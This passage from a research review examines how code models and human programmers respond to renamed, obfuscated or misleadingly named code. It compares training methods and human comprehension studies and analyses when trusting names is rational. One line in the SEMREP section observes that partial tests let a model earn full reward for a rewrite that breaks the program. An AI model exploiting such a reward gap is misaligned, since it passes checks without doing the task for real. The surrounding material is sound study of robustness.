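|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| DOBF | 37.9 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| ObscuraCoder | 45.3 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 23.6 |

ObscuraCoder outperformed standard training by 31% to 37% on ReCode and by 41% on the ordinary problems, so much of the gain on ReCode may come from better programming in general rather than greater robustness to edits.

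Obfuscated code and translation pairs took up 88 billion of the 272 billion training tokens, leaving less than half as much room for ordinary code. Adding the pairs after standard pretraining raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's ReCode scores by only about a point. Paul and colleagues conclude that this training has to come early, but the late version also used only 8 billion tokens of pairs, compared with 58 billion in the full method.

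Training on a larger amount of ordinary data may work just as well. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, beat ObscuraCoder on all three ReCode scores despite being less than half its size. Paul and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test their method on larger models.

### Rewarding equivalent rewrites

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, train a model to produce equivalent programs itself. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the first stage, the model rewrites a program and receives

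reward = α × (1 if it compiles) + β × (1 if it gives the same outputs on the tests)

where α and β set the weight of each part. Exact copies don't count. The second stage trains the model to edit code as instructed and adds a reward for passing tests of the requested change. When the finished system edits a program, it first writes an equivalent version and then changes that.

For the robustness test, Li and colleagues altered the docstrings, syntax and layout in EditBench, a set of real requests to edit code. They started from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and compared SEMREP with a version that had the same amount of training, all of it on editing:

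| Model | Original, % solved | Altered, % solved | Results unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.7 | 50.9 | 75.0 |
| SEMREP | 57.4 | 53.7 | 88.9 |
| o4-mini | 57.4 | 53.7 | 83.3 |

SEMREP made individual results much steadier: about 12 changed with it and 27 without it, assuming a benchmark of 108 problems, which fits the percentages. But it didn't clearly reduce the average loss, which was 3.7 points with SEMREP and 2.8 for the version trained only on editing. Li and colleagues don't report how many results would change if the models tried the original problems again.

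The method also needs good tests. If the tests run only part of a program, the model can earn the full reward for a rewrite that breaks the rest.

### Edits the model hasn't trained on

Training on one kind of edit could teach a model to follow what code does, or only to ignore that edit. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They trained six vulnerability detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on code altered by one kind of edit, then tested them on either the same edit or a different one. The 11 edits included renaming, reordering parameters and inserting dead code. These are the average changes in score from the unaltered baseline, in points:

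| Training code | Test code | Devign dataset | VulDeePecker dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited | Same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Different edit | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training the detectors on the same edit used in the test recovered most of the lost performance, while training on a different edit lowered performance further. The detectors had evidently learned to ignore particular edits. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the lost performance, perhaps because some of those edits were similar to the one in the test. For example, several of them added comments.

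Earlier studies had seemed more encouraging because they tested models on edits closely related to the ones used in training. Risse and Böhme point out that Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on variable names chosen by an attack and tested it on random names. Both edits rename variables, so success on the random names doesn't show that the model would cope with dead code.

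The models in this experiment are all small and old, and their losses were only a few points to begin with. ObscuraCoder offers a newer but less direct test. It trained mainly on renamed code but also did better on ReCode's layout and syntax edits, which could reflect either broader robustness or its general improvement.

### Why false names kept their influence

Face/Off, which gives programs the names from an unrelated donor program, provides a later test within one family of edits. Shen and colleagues trained three small models to summarise code with its original names, with placeholders, or with an equal mixture of the two. None of the models trained on donor names. These are CodeT5's scores for word overlap with a reference summary:

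| Names in training | Tested on original | Tested on placeholders | Tested on donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Training only on placeholders helped with donor names but lowered the score on original code. The mixture did not lower that score, but it helped much less with donor names. The other two models showed a similar pattern. A likely reason is that every descriptive name in the mixture was accurate, so the model could learn to work without names, but training never penalized it for relying on them when they were present.

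For larger models, Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One added examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other warned that names might have changed and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Both raised some scores on code with donor names, but neither closed the gap with scores on code with the original names.

Training a model to ignore false names can close only part of that gap, because it doesn't restore the true names. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 with the original names, 15.0 with placeholders and 12.8 with donor names, so ignoring the false names completely would recover only about 2 of the 6 lost points. Shen and colleagues suggest that models rely heavily on names because names predict behaviour so well in training data, though they didn't test this.

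### Subtracting the effect of names

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, try to reduce the influence of misleading names without discarding names altogether. Their method, CREAM, trains one model on three versions of each program: the code without its names, the names alone, and the two together. When the model answers, it scores each possible answer as

Z_code + Z_both + (1 − α) × Z_names

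where each Z is the score from one version and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the names-only score to remove. This is a form of counterfactual reasoning, because it estimates what the model would have answered from the names alone.

In one of their examples, a model correctly named a function `sort`, but switched to `open` when the variable `arr` became `f`, a common name for a file. Suppose the scores in such a case were:

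| Version | `sort` | `open` |
|---|---|---|
| Code without names | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |
| Names alone | 0 | 5 |
| Total with α = 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Total with α = 0.6 | 6 | 5 |

CREAM raised CodeBERT's average score for naming functions from 17.9 to 26.1 on code with random names from other programs. The score on the original code barely changed, from 40.8 to 40.5, so CodeBERT still did much worse on the renamed code.

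Most of CREAM's improvement came from its training, which included code without names and so resembled augmentation, rather than from the subtraction. On renamed PHP programs, CREAM raised the score from 23.4 to 35.8, but it already reached 31.3 with α set to 0. Increasing α kept improving scores on renamed code, but beyond roughly 0.6 it lowered scores on the original code. A fixed α reduces the direct effect of every name, accurate or not.

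### Normalising code first

Another option is to convert every program to a standard form before the model reads it, for example by replacing names with placeholders, deleting comments and standardising the layout. *TransformCode* (2023) combines this normalisation with contrastive learning. If two versions become exactly the same text, the model can't give them different answers except by chance, which training can't guarantee.

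The guarantee covers only the differences that the conversion removes. No conversion can produce the same text for two programs exactly when they behave the same, because comparing the texts would then decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and no algorithm can do that for every pair.

Rewriting code into a standard form can remove useful information. Gao and colleagues found that replacing all names with placeholders lowered scores for naming functions by 13.3% in Java and 30.2% in Python. Deleting comments can also lose information, but standardising the layout usually does little harm.

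### Missing changes that matter

A good model also has to notice small edits that do change behaviour, such as `== 0` becoming `== 1`.

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) used a framework called EMPICA to test whether models ignore edits that preserve behaviour and notice edits that change it. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, first wrote solutions to HumanEval problems. The researchers then edited each model's own solutions, so that unfamiliar code wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. Four kinds of edit preserved behaviour, and four others changed it, for example by negating a condition or removing an `if`.

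In output prediction, the models kept their answer for 64% of the harmless edits and 53% of the edits that changed behaviour, a difference of only 11 points. Some of the answers they kept after behaviour-changing edits may have been right, because such an edit doesn't always change the output for a given input. For example, `count_even` returns 1 for [1, 2] whether it counts even or odd numbers.

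Summaries were even less sensitive. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, summaries before and after an edit scored about 0.9 whether or not the edit changed behaviour. In one case, Nguyen and colleagues negated two conditions in a function that checks for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama's summary stayed much the same.

Risse and Böhme found a similar problem with security fixes. They paired about 13,000 vulnerable functions with the developers' corrected versions. Detectors trained on the standard data correctly classified only 43.4% of these functions on average, where guessing would score 50%. A fix can be very small, and the detectors often labelled the corrected function as vulnerable too.

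These models missed real changes even though they had no special training to ignore harmless ones. Neither study measured whether such training makes the problem worse, but some of the methods could. ContraCode, for example, compares each program with variants of other programs, but Jain and colleagues didn't specifically look for near-copies that behave differently, so the model may rarely have to distinguish `== 0` from `== 1`.

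Training on near-copies can make detectors more accurate on similar pairs but less accurate on the standard test. When Risse and Böhme trained the detectors on pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions, accuracy on new pairs rose to 59.8%. On the standard test, these detectors scored 55.9%, compared with 65.7% for those trained on the standard data.

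## How human programmers cope with the same changes

Changes that cause models to make errors can also slow down or mislead people. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in short functions. One function should have collected the curly brackets in a text but added them to the wrong list. The identifiers were whole words such as `customer`, abbreviations such as `cus`, or single letters.

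The developers found mistakes 19% faster when names were whole words, and abbreviations were no better than single letters. An earlier report on the experiment, *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, gives median times of 85 seconds with words and 100 with single letters. The functions also had comments, so the developers still had some help when the names weren't descriptive.

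### Names that misled professionals

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson tested variable names from real code, some of which turned out to be bad. They asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from popular Java libraries, with the method names hidden. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others began with single letters and saw the original names in two later stages.

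For three of the methods, the original names clearly saved time. One of these methods reverses part of an array. Developers needed 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand it with the original names, and 7 to 19 minutes when they started from single letters. Those who started from single letters also didn't notice that the last position was excluded until the name `endIndexExclusive` appeared, although the code subtracts 1 to exclude it.

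For two other methods, the original names did harm:

- One method swaps individual characters, so it might turn every `a` into `x` and every `b` into `y`. Its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start wrongly concluded that it replaces one whole string with another.
- The other method shortens a text by cutting out the middle. It stores a number under the name `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". Of the developers who saw the original names from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer.

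Everyone who first saw single-letter names explained both methods correctly, even though they later saw the misleading names too. A misleading name may therefore mislead programmers mainly by shaping their first impression. The groups were tiny, but the other programmers' errors are notable because Avidan and Feitelson hadn't chosen the methods for their bad names.

### Familiarity and mental effort

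In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 11 programmers as they read code. Several brain areas were less active when the code contained familiar cues than when the programmers had to work out its meaning line by line. The researchers take this as a sign of lower mental effort.

The programmers had studied the familiar programs just before the scan, and only had to judge whether the code did the same thing as a program they had studied. For the unfamiliar programs, they had to work out the output. The difference in brain activity may therefore come from recognition or from the easier task, much as a model may do well on a benchmark it has memorised. When Siegmund and colleagues varied only the names or the layout of the familiar programs, they found no significant difference in activity.

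### Control-flow flattening

The closest human counterpart to the tests on models also includes control-flow flattening, which obfuscation tools use to hide the order in which a program runs. Flattening cuts the program into blocks and puts them inside a single loop. A variable records which block comes next. A flattened `count_even` could look like this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    state = 0
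    while state != 3:
        if state == 0:
            count = 0
            i = 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if i < len(numbers) else 3
        elif state == 2:
            if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
                count += 1
            i += 1
            state = 1
    return count
```

State 0 sets the starting values, state 1 checks whether any numbers remain, and state 2 examines one number. The original loop remains only as a jump back and forth between states 1 and 2. Flattening also adds work, so this version takes 47 steps on [1, 2, 4], compared with 15 for the ordinary `while` version.

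### Fifty students and five versions

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of code. They used ten Python and ten JavaScript functions, all under 15 lines long, and made five versions of each. Each student answered 12 questions in up to 75 minutes and could use pencil and paper but could not run the code. No student saw two versions of the same function.

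These are the percentages of right answers:

| Version | Both languages | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 52.5 | 21.3 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 50.0 | 26.2 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 42.6 | 25.8 |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 31.1 | 48.2 | 15.9 |

Every change lowered students' accuracy in JavaScript, by up to 27 points, and raised it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that students were inclined to guess when they saw the original Python names, and that removing the names made them trace the code. Because the combined figures mask these opposite trends, names appear to matter little and control flow somewhat more.

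Chance is another possible explanation. Each version had only about 60 answers in each language, so the 15-point gain in Python with meaningless names has a standard error of about 9 points. Even the largest drop in the combined figures, 9.4 points, has a standard error of about 6 points.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about names. The "original" functions were already called `myFunct`, so switching to meaningless names removed only the clues in the variable names, as in CRUXEval. The misleading names came from unrelated functions. For example, a function that computes a number sequence was renamed `smoothArea`, which is confusing but doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer, whereas `sum_odd` would.

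The control-flow changes differed between the languages too. The JavaScript tool replaced simple operations such as `x == y` with calls to functions stored elsewhere. It also wrote numbers in hexadecimal, which some students couldn't read, and these students gave answers such as "0x0". Some of the loss in JavaScript may therefore have had little to do with following the order of execution.

#### More time, and sometimes better answers

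The students spent an average of 140 seconds on an original function and about a minute longer on each kind of altered version, so accuracy alone understates the changes' effect on them.

When names were misleading, students took longer over right answers than wrong ones in both languages, whereas in most other conditions right answers were quicker. Nguyen and colleagues think that hasty readers trusted the names and slower ones checked them against the code. Similarly, a chain of thought helps models resist false hints. But the students chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful in general.

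Students who spent a very long time on a question usually got it wrong. Some questions were also laborious whatever the names were. One asked for the 14th value of a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three. Only one of the 12 students who saw it with its original or misleading names correctly answered 927. Many of the others gave a number close to 14 or a small Fibonacci number, which suggests that they guessed instead of doing the sums.

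### Small models on the same functions

The 20 functions are the same ones that Le and colleagues used in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* to test small models. They tested seven in all, the largest with 8 billion parameters. These are the percentages of right answers for the students and the two best models:

| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
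| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Misleading names lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 12 points and the students' by only 2.4. The students' figure is uncertain enough that their true loss could also be 12 points, so the difference doesn't establish that people resist misleading names better. In JavaScript, the students' score fell by 17 points and the model's by about 20.

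Le and colleagues also tested whether the same questions were hard for models and students. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of difficulty is the same for both groups and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The four reasoning models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the students. The three models without reasoning training had correlations of 0.02 to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

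A moderate correlation is about as much as this data could be expected to show. The students gave 600 answers to 100 different versions of the functions, about six per version, so the estimate of how hard people found each version is very rough.

A model can share people's difficulties and still be bad at the task. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation, 0.47, but averaged only 3% to 6% correct. That average is a poor measure of its ability, because Le and colleagues used 21 prompts, 14 of which encouraged quick answers. With a prompt that asked for line-by-line tracing and included a worked example, Phi-4-mini got 65% of the original functions right.

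They also compared effort, using a separate set of 50 problems. When the models answered correctly, their reasoning averaged 911 tokens on the original code and 976 with altered control flow, an increase of 7%. The students' time rose by roughly 40% as soon as anything changed, then stayed about level. Tokens and seconds measure different things, but these models' effort seems to have changed much less than the students' did.

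All seven models are much weaker than frontier models. When Spiess and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on CRUXEval, it solved 65.1% of the original problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.1%. The match between small reasoning models and students may not extend to a model that rarely fails.

### Does experience protect people from false names?

Students with more than a year's experience in a language appeared to do better when names were misleading, scoring 55.6% on that code and 40.5% on the original. Le and colleagues call these students experts and conclude that experts rely less on names and more on structure. They add that no model showed the same improvement.

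The percentages correspond to about 15 right answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 without them. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so the 15-point gain could easily be due to chance. The group also scored low on the original code, below the 45.1% scored by students with less experience, which left unusual room for improvement. A year of undergraduate programming is also a modest standard for expertise.

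An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested 88 Java developers and found that descriptive names helped them find mistakes about 14% faster. The benefit was clear only for the more experienced developers. Experience may teach people to make better use of names, which would help when the names are accurate but could hurt when they aren't.

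### What a comparison with people can settle

Results from people can test whether an edit is harmless to any reader who follows the code. The students took longer after every kind of change, and some professionals misread working code because of its names. A model's failure after such a change is therefore not enough to show that it lacks an ability that people have. These results do not settle whether people or models should rely on names at all.

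It is much harder to show that people and models fail for the same reason. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) looks for a shared cause by comparing brain recordings from 24 programmers with the predictions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The study used pairs of short Java programs that do the same thing, one clear and one confusing. For example, a confusing program uses the single statement `R = 3 + V1++` to set `R` to 3 plus `V1` and then increase `V1` by 1, while the clear version uses two statements.

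In the confusing programs, text to which the model assigned a lower probability tended to produce a stronger brain signal associated with confusion in programmers, with a correlation of 0.47. In the clear versions, the correlation was only 0.05. The constructions that confuse programmers seem to be the same ones that the model treats as unlikely, but a model may assign an expression a low probability and still work out its value correctly.

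A more direct test would check whether people and models both give the wrong answer that a name like `sum_odd` implies. The student experiment could not test this because its names were too unrelated to the code.

Comparisons between programmers and models also have to match their working conditions. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that professional programmers use documentation, web browsers and development tools as well as the code itself. A student working on paper is a reasonable comparison for a model that can write out its steps but can't run anything, while the fair comparison for a coding agent is a developer who can run the tests.

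## Whether relying on names and comments is a mistake

Whether relying on names is a mistake depends on the question and on how well the reader can follow the code. Programmers choose names to describe what their code does, so names are good evidence. But Python runs a function the same way whether it is called `count_even` or `f`, so it seems to be a flaw when a model's answer about the output changes with the name.

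### The case that it is a flaw

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image model that recognises cows on grass but not elsewhere, because it has learned to look for grass.

An ordinary test, which uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, can't expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. It had learned to classify by position, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that it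 should use shape instead.

Names can give a code model a shortcut. If almost every function named `count_even` does count even numbers, a model that relies on the name scores about the same as one that follows the operations. Renaming the functions distinguishes the two models. The shortcut fails where names are missing, as in decompiled code, or where an attacker has chosen them.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of an actor's name in a film review. The name is informative about whether the review is positive if reviews that mention a popular actor usually are, but the answer is invariant to the name because swapping it for another actor's shouldn't change the answer. A function's name is likewise informative about its output, because the programmer's purpose shapes both the name and the code, but changing only the name leaves the output the same.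 Eisenstein warns that correlations of this kind are unlikely to hold in new settings. Malware with harmless-sounding function names would be one such setting.

Eisenstein's main conclusion is more cautious, however. Almost every word in a text correlates with the answer to some degree, so only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are a problem.

### The case that it is rational

The opposing argument starts from how regular real code is. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained simple statistical models to predict each token from the few before it. The remaining uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 256 equally likely options for English text (roughly 8 bits), but only 8 to 16 for Java (3 to 4 bits). About half of the models' correct suggestions for the next token were specific to the project and not Java keywords, so the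 regularity extends to the words programmers choose.

The work of Hindle and colleagues supports trusting names only indirectly. They removed all comments and measured how predictable the text was, not whether the names were accurate. Name recovery tools such as JSNice are better evidence, since guessing a name from the surrounding code can work only if names and code are related.

The second part of the argument is that following code is hard. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, conjecture that programmers write repetitive code partly because code takes so much mental effort to read and write. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, describe code as having one channel for the computer and another for people, much as Le and colleagues later did. Someone who sees the name `quicksort`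 knows at once that the function sorts and can skip stepping through it.

Stepping through code can also go wrong, even for experts. Casalnuovo and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of security flaws in processors. It arose because highly experienced engineers hadn't fully understood the security assumptions other developers were making.

Like a person, a language model that can't run a program has to infer its most likely meaning from the available clues, whereas a computer can interpret the program in only one way. The later magazine version of *On the Naturalness of Software* proposes using Bayes' rule to handle such clues, treating features that are easy to read as fallible evidence of properties that are hard to compute.

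### When to believe the name

Suppose a function does either A or B. Its name suggests A, but a reader who traces the code concludes B. Let functions that do A be 50 times as likely to have this name as functions that do B, and let the reader trace correctly with probability a. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, then

odds in favour of the name = 50 × (1 − a) / a

If a reader traces code with 90% accuracy and the trace contradicts the name, the odds are 50 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 5.6 to 1, in favour of the name, so the reader should believe the name. At 99.5% accuracy, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the code. The odds are even at about 98%, where the reader's tracing is wrong as often as the names are.

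The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The 50 is invented.** One classifier flagged about 15% of human-written comments as not matching their code. If all of those were false, a comment would deserve odds of only about 6 to 1, and even the 90% reader should side with the code.
- **The prior odds are even.** If functions that do B were three times as common as those that do A, the first reader's odds in favour of the name would fall from 5.6 to 1.9.
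- **The evidence is independent.** In practice, a name can bias the tracing. Suppose the reader traces correctly 98% of the time when the name is true but only 70% when it is false. A trace that contradicts the name then favours the code by 0.70 / 0.02, or 35 to 1, and the odds for the name shrink to 1.4 to 1.
- **There are only two possible answers.** If tracing errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the 90% reader would land on B by mistake only 1% of the time. The trace would then favour B by 90 to 1, and the reader should side with the code.

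If a second, independent trace with 90% accuracy gives the same result, the two traces together favour the code by 81 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the name. But a model that retraces a program may repeat its mistake, so its second trace is weaker evidence than an independent one.

### What this predicts for reasoning models

A model that traces code more accurately should give names and comments less weight. Consistent with this, writing out the steps in a chain of thought more than halved the average drop in score from false hints in CodeCrash. By the same calculation, false text should do more harm when the code is harder to trace. When models answered directly, false hints lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, whose functions are simpler.

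o3-mini is an exception. At high effort, it lost no more than 1.8 points when CodeCrash combined placeholder names with garbage code and strange conditions, so it could evidently trace at least 98% of the programs without help from names. Yet a single false hint cost it 28 points on LiveCodeBench. For that much trust to be reasonable, comments that state a result would have to be wrong less than about 2% of the time. This looks like more reliance than the evidence supports.

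Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* how such excess reliance could arise. They trained small networks on artificial data with two clues to the right label. One was right 90% of the time. The other was right 85% of the time, but its signal was 64 times as strong, which made it easier to extract. The networks relied on the easier clue more than the best possible classifier would have, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

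A name is an easy clue in this sense because a model can read it in one place, whereas working out what the program does may take many steps. But Hermann and colleagues studied small classifiers and image models, so it's uncertain how far their result applies to language models that write code.

### Tests in which every name is false

Many robustness tests make every name in a program misleading. The best strategy for such a test can be a poor one for ordinary code. Suppose that one name in 51 is false, which corresponds to odds of 50 to 1, and that every question has two possible answers:

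| Reader | Right in ordinary code | Right when every name is false |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the name | 98% | 0% |
| Ignores names, traces with 90% accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Ignores names, traces with 99.5% accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The first reader does better than the second in ordinary code but gets nothing right in the test. Shen and colleagues similarly describe the false names and placeholders in their own experiments as stress tests that don't estimate how often models fail in real projects.

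In Face/Off, GPT-4o-mini completed 88.2% of functions correctly with the original names and 73.2% with names from another program. Weighting these two results by how common each kind of name is would give a rough estimate of everyday accuracy. If 2% of real functions had names that misleading, the model's expected accuracy would be 87.9%, only 0.3 points lower than with the original names.

That average doesn't help someone reviewing code from an attacker, who can make every name false. Casalnuovo and colleagues propose using names and comments to decide which code to test first, but only in a "non-adversarial setting".

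### Questions that the code can't settle

In output prediction, the complete code determines the answer, so names are useful only as a check against mistakes in tracing the code.

A model may need names to summarize a program, because the rest of the code may not contain the program's intent. Tracing can show that a program multiplies a price by 0.2, but not that 0.2 is a tax rate. Le and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands a program's intent should behave the same when the program's names change, but this is too strict for summaries.

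Renaming should therefore damage a summary more when the programmer put more information into the names. The results of Le and colleagues fit this. Renaming seriously damaged summaries in ClassEval, where variable names have a median length of about eight characters, but did little damage in LiveCodeBench, where the median is about two.

Names also matter when part of the code is missing. If a function calls `is_prime(n)` and another file defines `is_prime`, the name may be the only evidence of what the call does. Shen and colleagues tested this by renaming outside functions and variables within each program. A line near the top linked each new name to the original, so the program still worked, but the code below used only the new name. The models' accuracy at matching code with descriptions fell a further 2 to 4 points compared with programs that had placeholders and a similar amount of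 dead code. Because the test also added lines, the comparison is less clean than a simple renaming.

In bug finding, a function's name or a comment can change the right answer. A function that counts odd numbers is correct if it is named `count_odd` but has a bug if it is named `count_even`. The two versions behave identically, but a reviewer should approve the first and report the second. The usual assumption in robustness tests therefore does not hold here, because different verdicts on equivalent programs can both be right.

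### Finding bugs from names

Pradel and Sen (2018) built *DeepBugs*, a bug finder that uses names. They point out that most conventional bug finders ignore names, and so give the same results whether a program's names are meaningful or arbitrary. Such tools miss mistakes that are obvious to a person. In one real example, a developer wrote `setTimeout(delay, fn)`, but this JavaScript function takes the function first and the delay second. Nothing in the call would look wrong if the arguments were named `a` and `b`.

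To train the tool, Pradel and Sen collected function calls and simple operations from 100,000 JavaScript files and assumed that nearly all were correct. They then made faulty copies, for example by swapping two arguments, and trained a classifier to tell them from the originals. The classifier represents each name as a list of numbers, and names that programmers use in similar ways, such as `name` and `Identifier`, have similar lists. It can therefore apply what it learned from one name to another that is spelled differently.

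They ran three versions of the detector on 50,000 other files and inspected each version's 50 highest-ranked warnings. Of the 150 warnings, 95 pointed to bugs and 7 to poor but working code, so 68% were useful. Lower-ranked warnings would probably be less reliable. Badly chosen names were the main cause of false alarms. For example, one program correctly added a variable to a width, but the variable's name, `each`, made the addition look like a mistake.

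In *Do Names Echo Semantics?*, Petrescu, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for similar mismatches in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Their tool examined casts, which convert a value from one type to another, and checked whether the name of the original value fitted the name of the variable that received it. On 271 hand-labelled casts, the tool reached a peak precision of 81% (the share of its warnings that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of problem casts it found). Some of the problems were only poor names, but Chromium's developers later fixed two of the casts the tool flagged.

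A model that gave the same answer whatever the names were could not find bugs in this way. Complete invariance can have other drawbacks. Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing misleading features from a model's input can lower its accuracy and make it more vulnerable to other misleading features. They also found a training method that avoided the loss in overall accuracy. Their experiments used online comments and photographs of faces, not code.

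### Calibrated reliance

A middle position is that a model should rely on names as much as their reliability warrants, given how well it can follow the code. Shen and colleagues take this view when they ask whether a model's dependence on names "remains calibrated" once the names are missing or wrong. Hermann and colleagues offer a way to measure it:

bias = the model's reliance on the easier clue − the best possible classifier's reliance on it

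Zero bias doesn't mean zero reliance. If the easier clue contains useful information, the best classifier uses it too.

Testing this on code would require varying both the reliability of the names and the difficulty of the tracing. Existing tests mostly compare programs with all their original names and programs in which every name is changed. A better experiment could work like this:

1. Write functions of different lengths, each with a true name and a false one that implies a particular wrong answer, as `sum_odd` does.
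2. Replace the names with placeholders and measure how accurately the model predicts the outputs at each length.
3. Show the model other functions from the same imaginary project, along with their real outputs, so that it can see how often the project's names are false.
4. Ask about a new function with a false name, and count how often the model gives the answer that the name implies.

For questions with two possible answers, and under the same assumptions as before, a calibrated model whose tracing contradicts the name should trust the following:

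| Names that are false | Tracing 70% accurate | Tracing 90% accurate | Tracing 99.5% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | name | name | code |
| 20% | name | code | code |
| 50% | code | code | code |

A model that followed false names equally often in every cell would be using a fixed shortcut. One that never followed them would do well on current robustness tests but lose accuracy in the three cells where the name is the better guide. A calibrated model would follow false names less often as they became more common and as the functions became easier to trace.

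The same functions could also test bug finding. The model would receive each function's name and code and classify whether they match. In this task it should report a mismatch rather than choose between the name and the code, because a developer needs to know about the mismatch.
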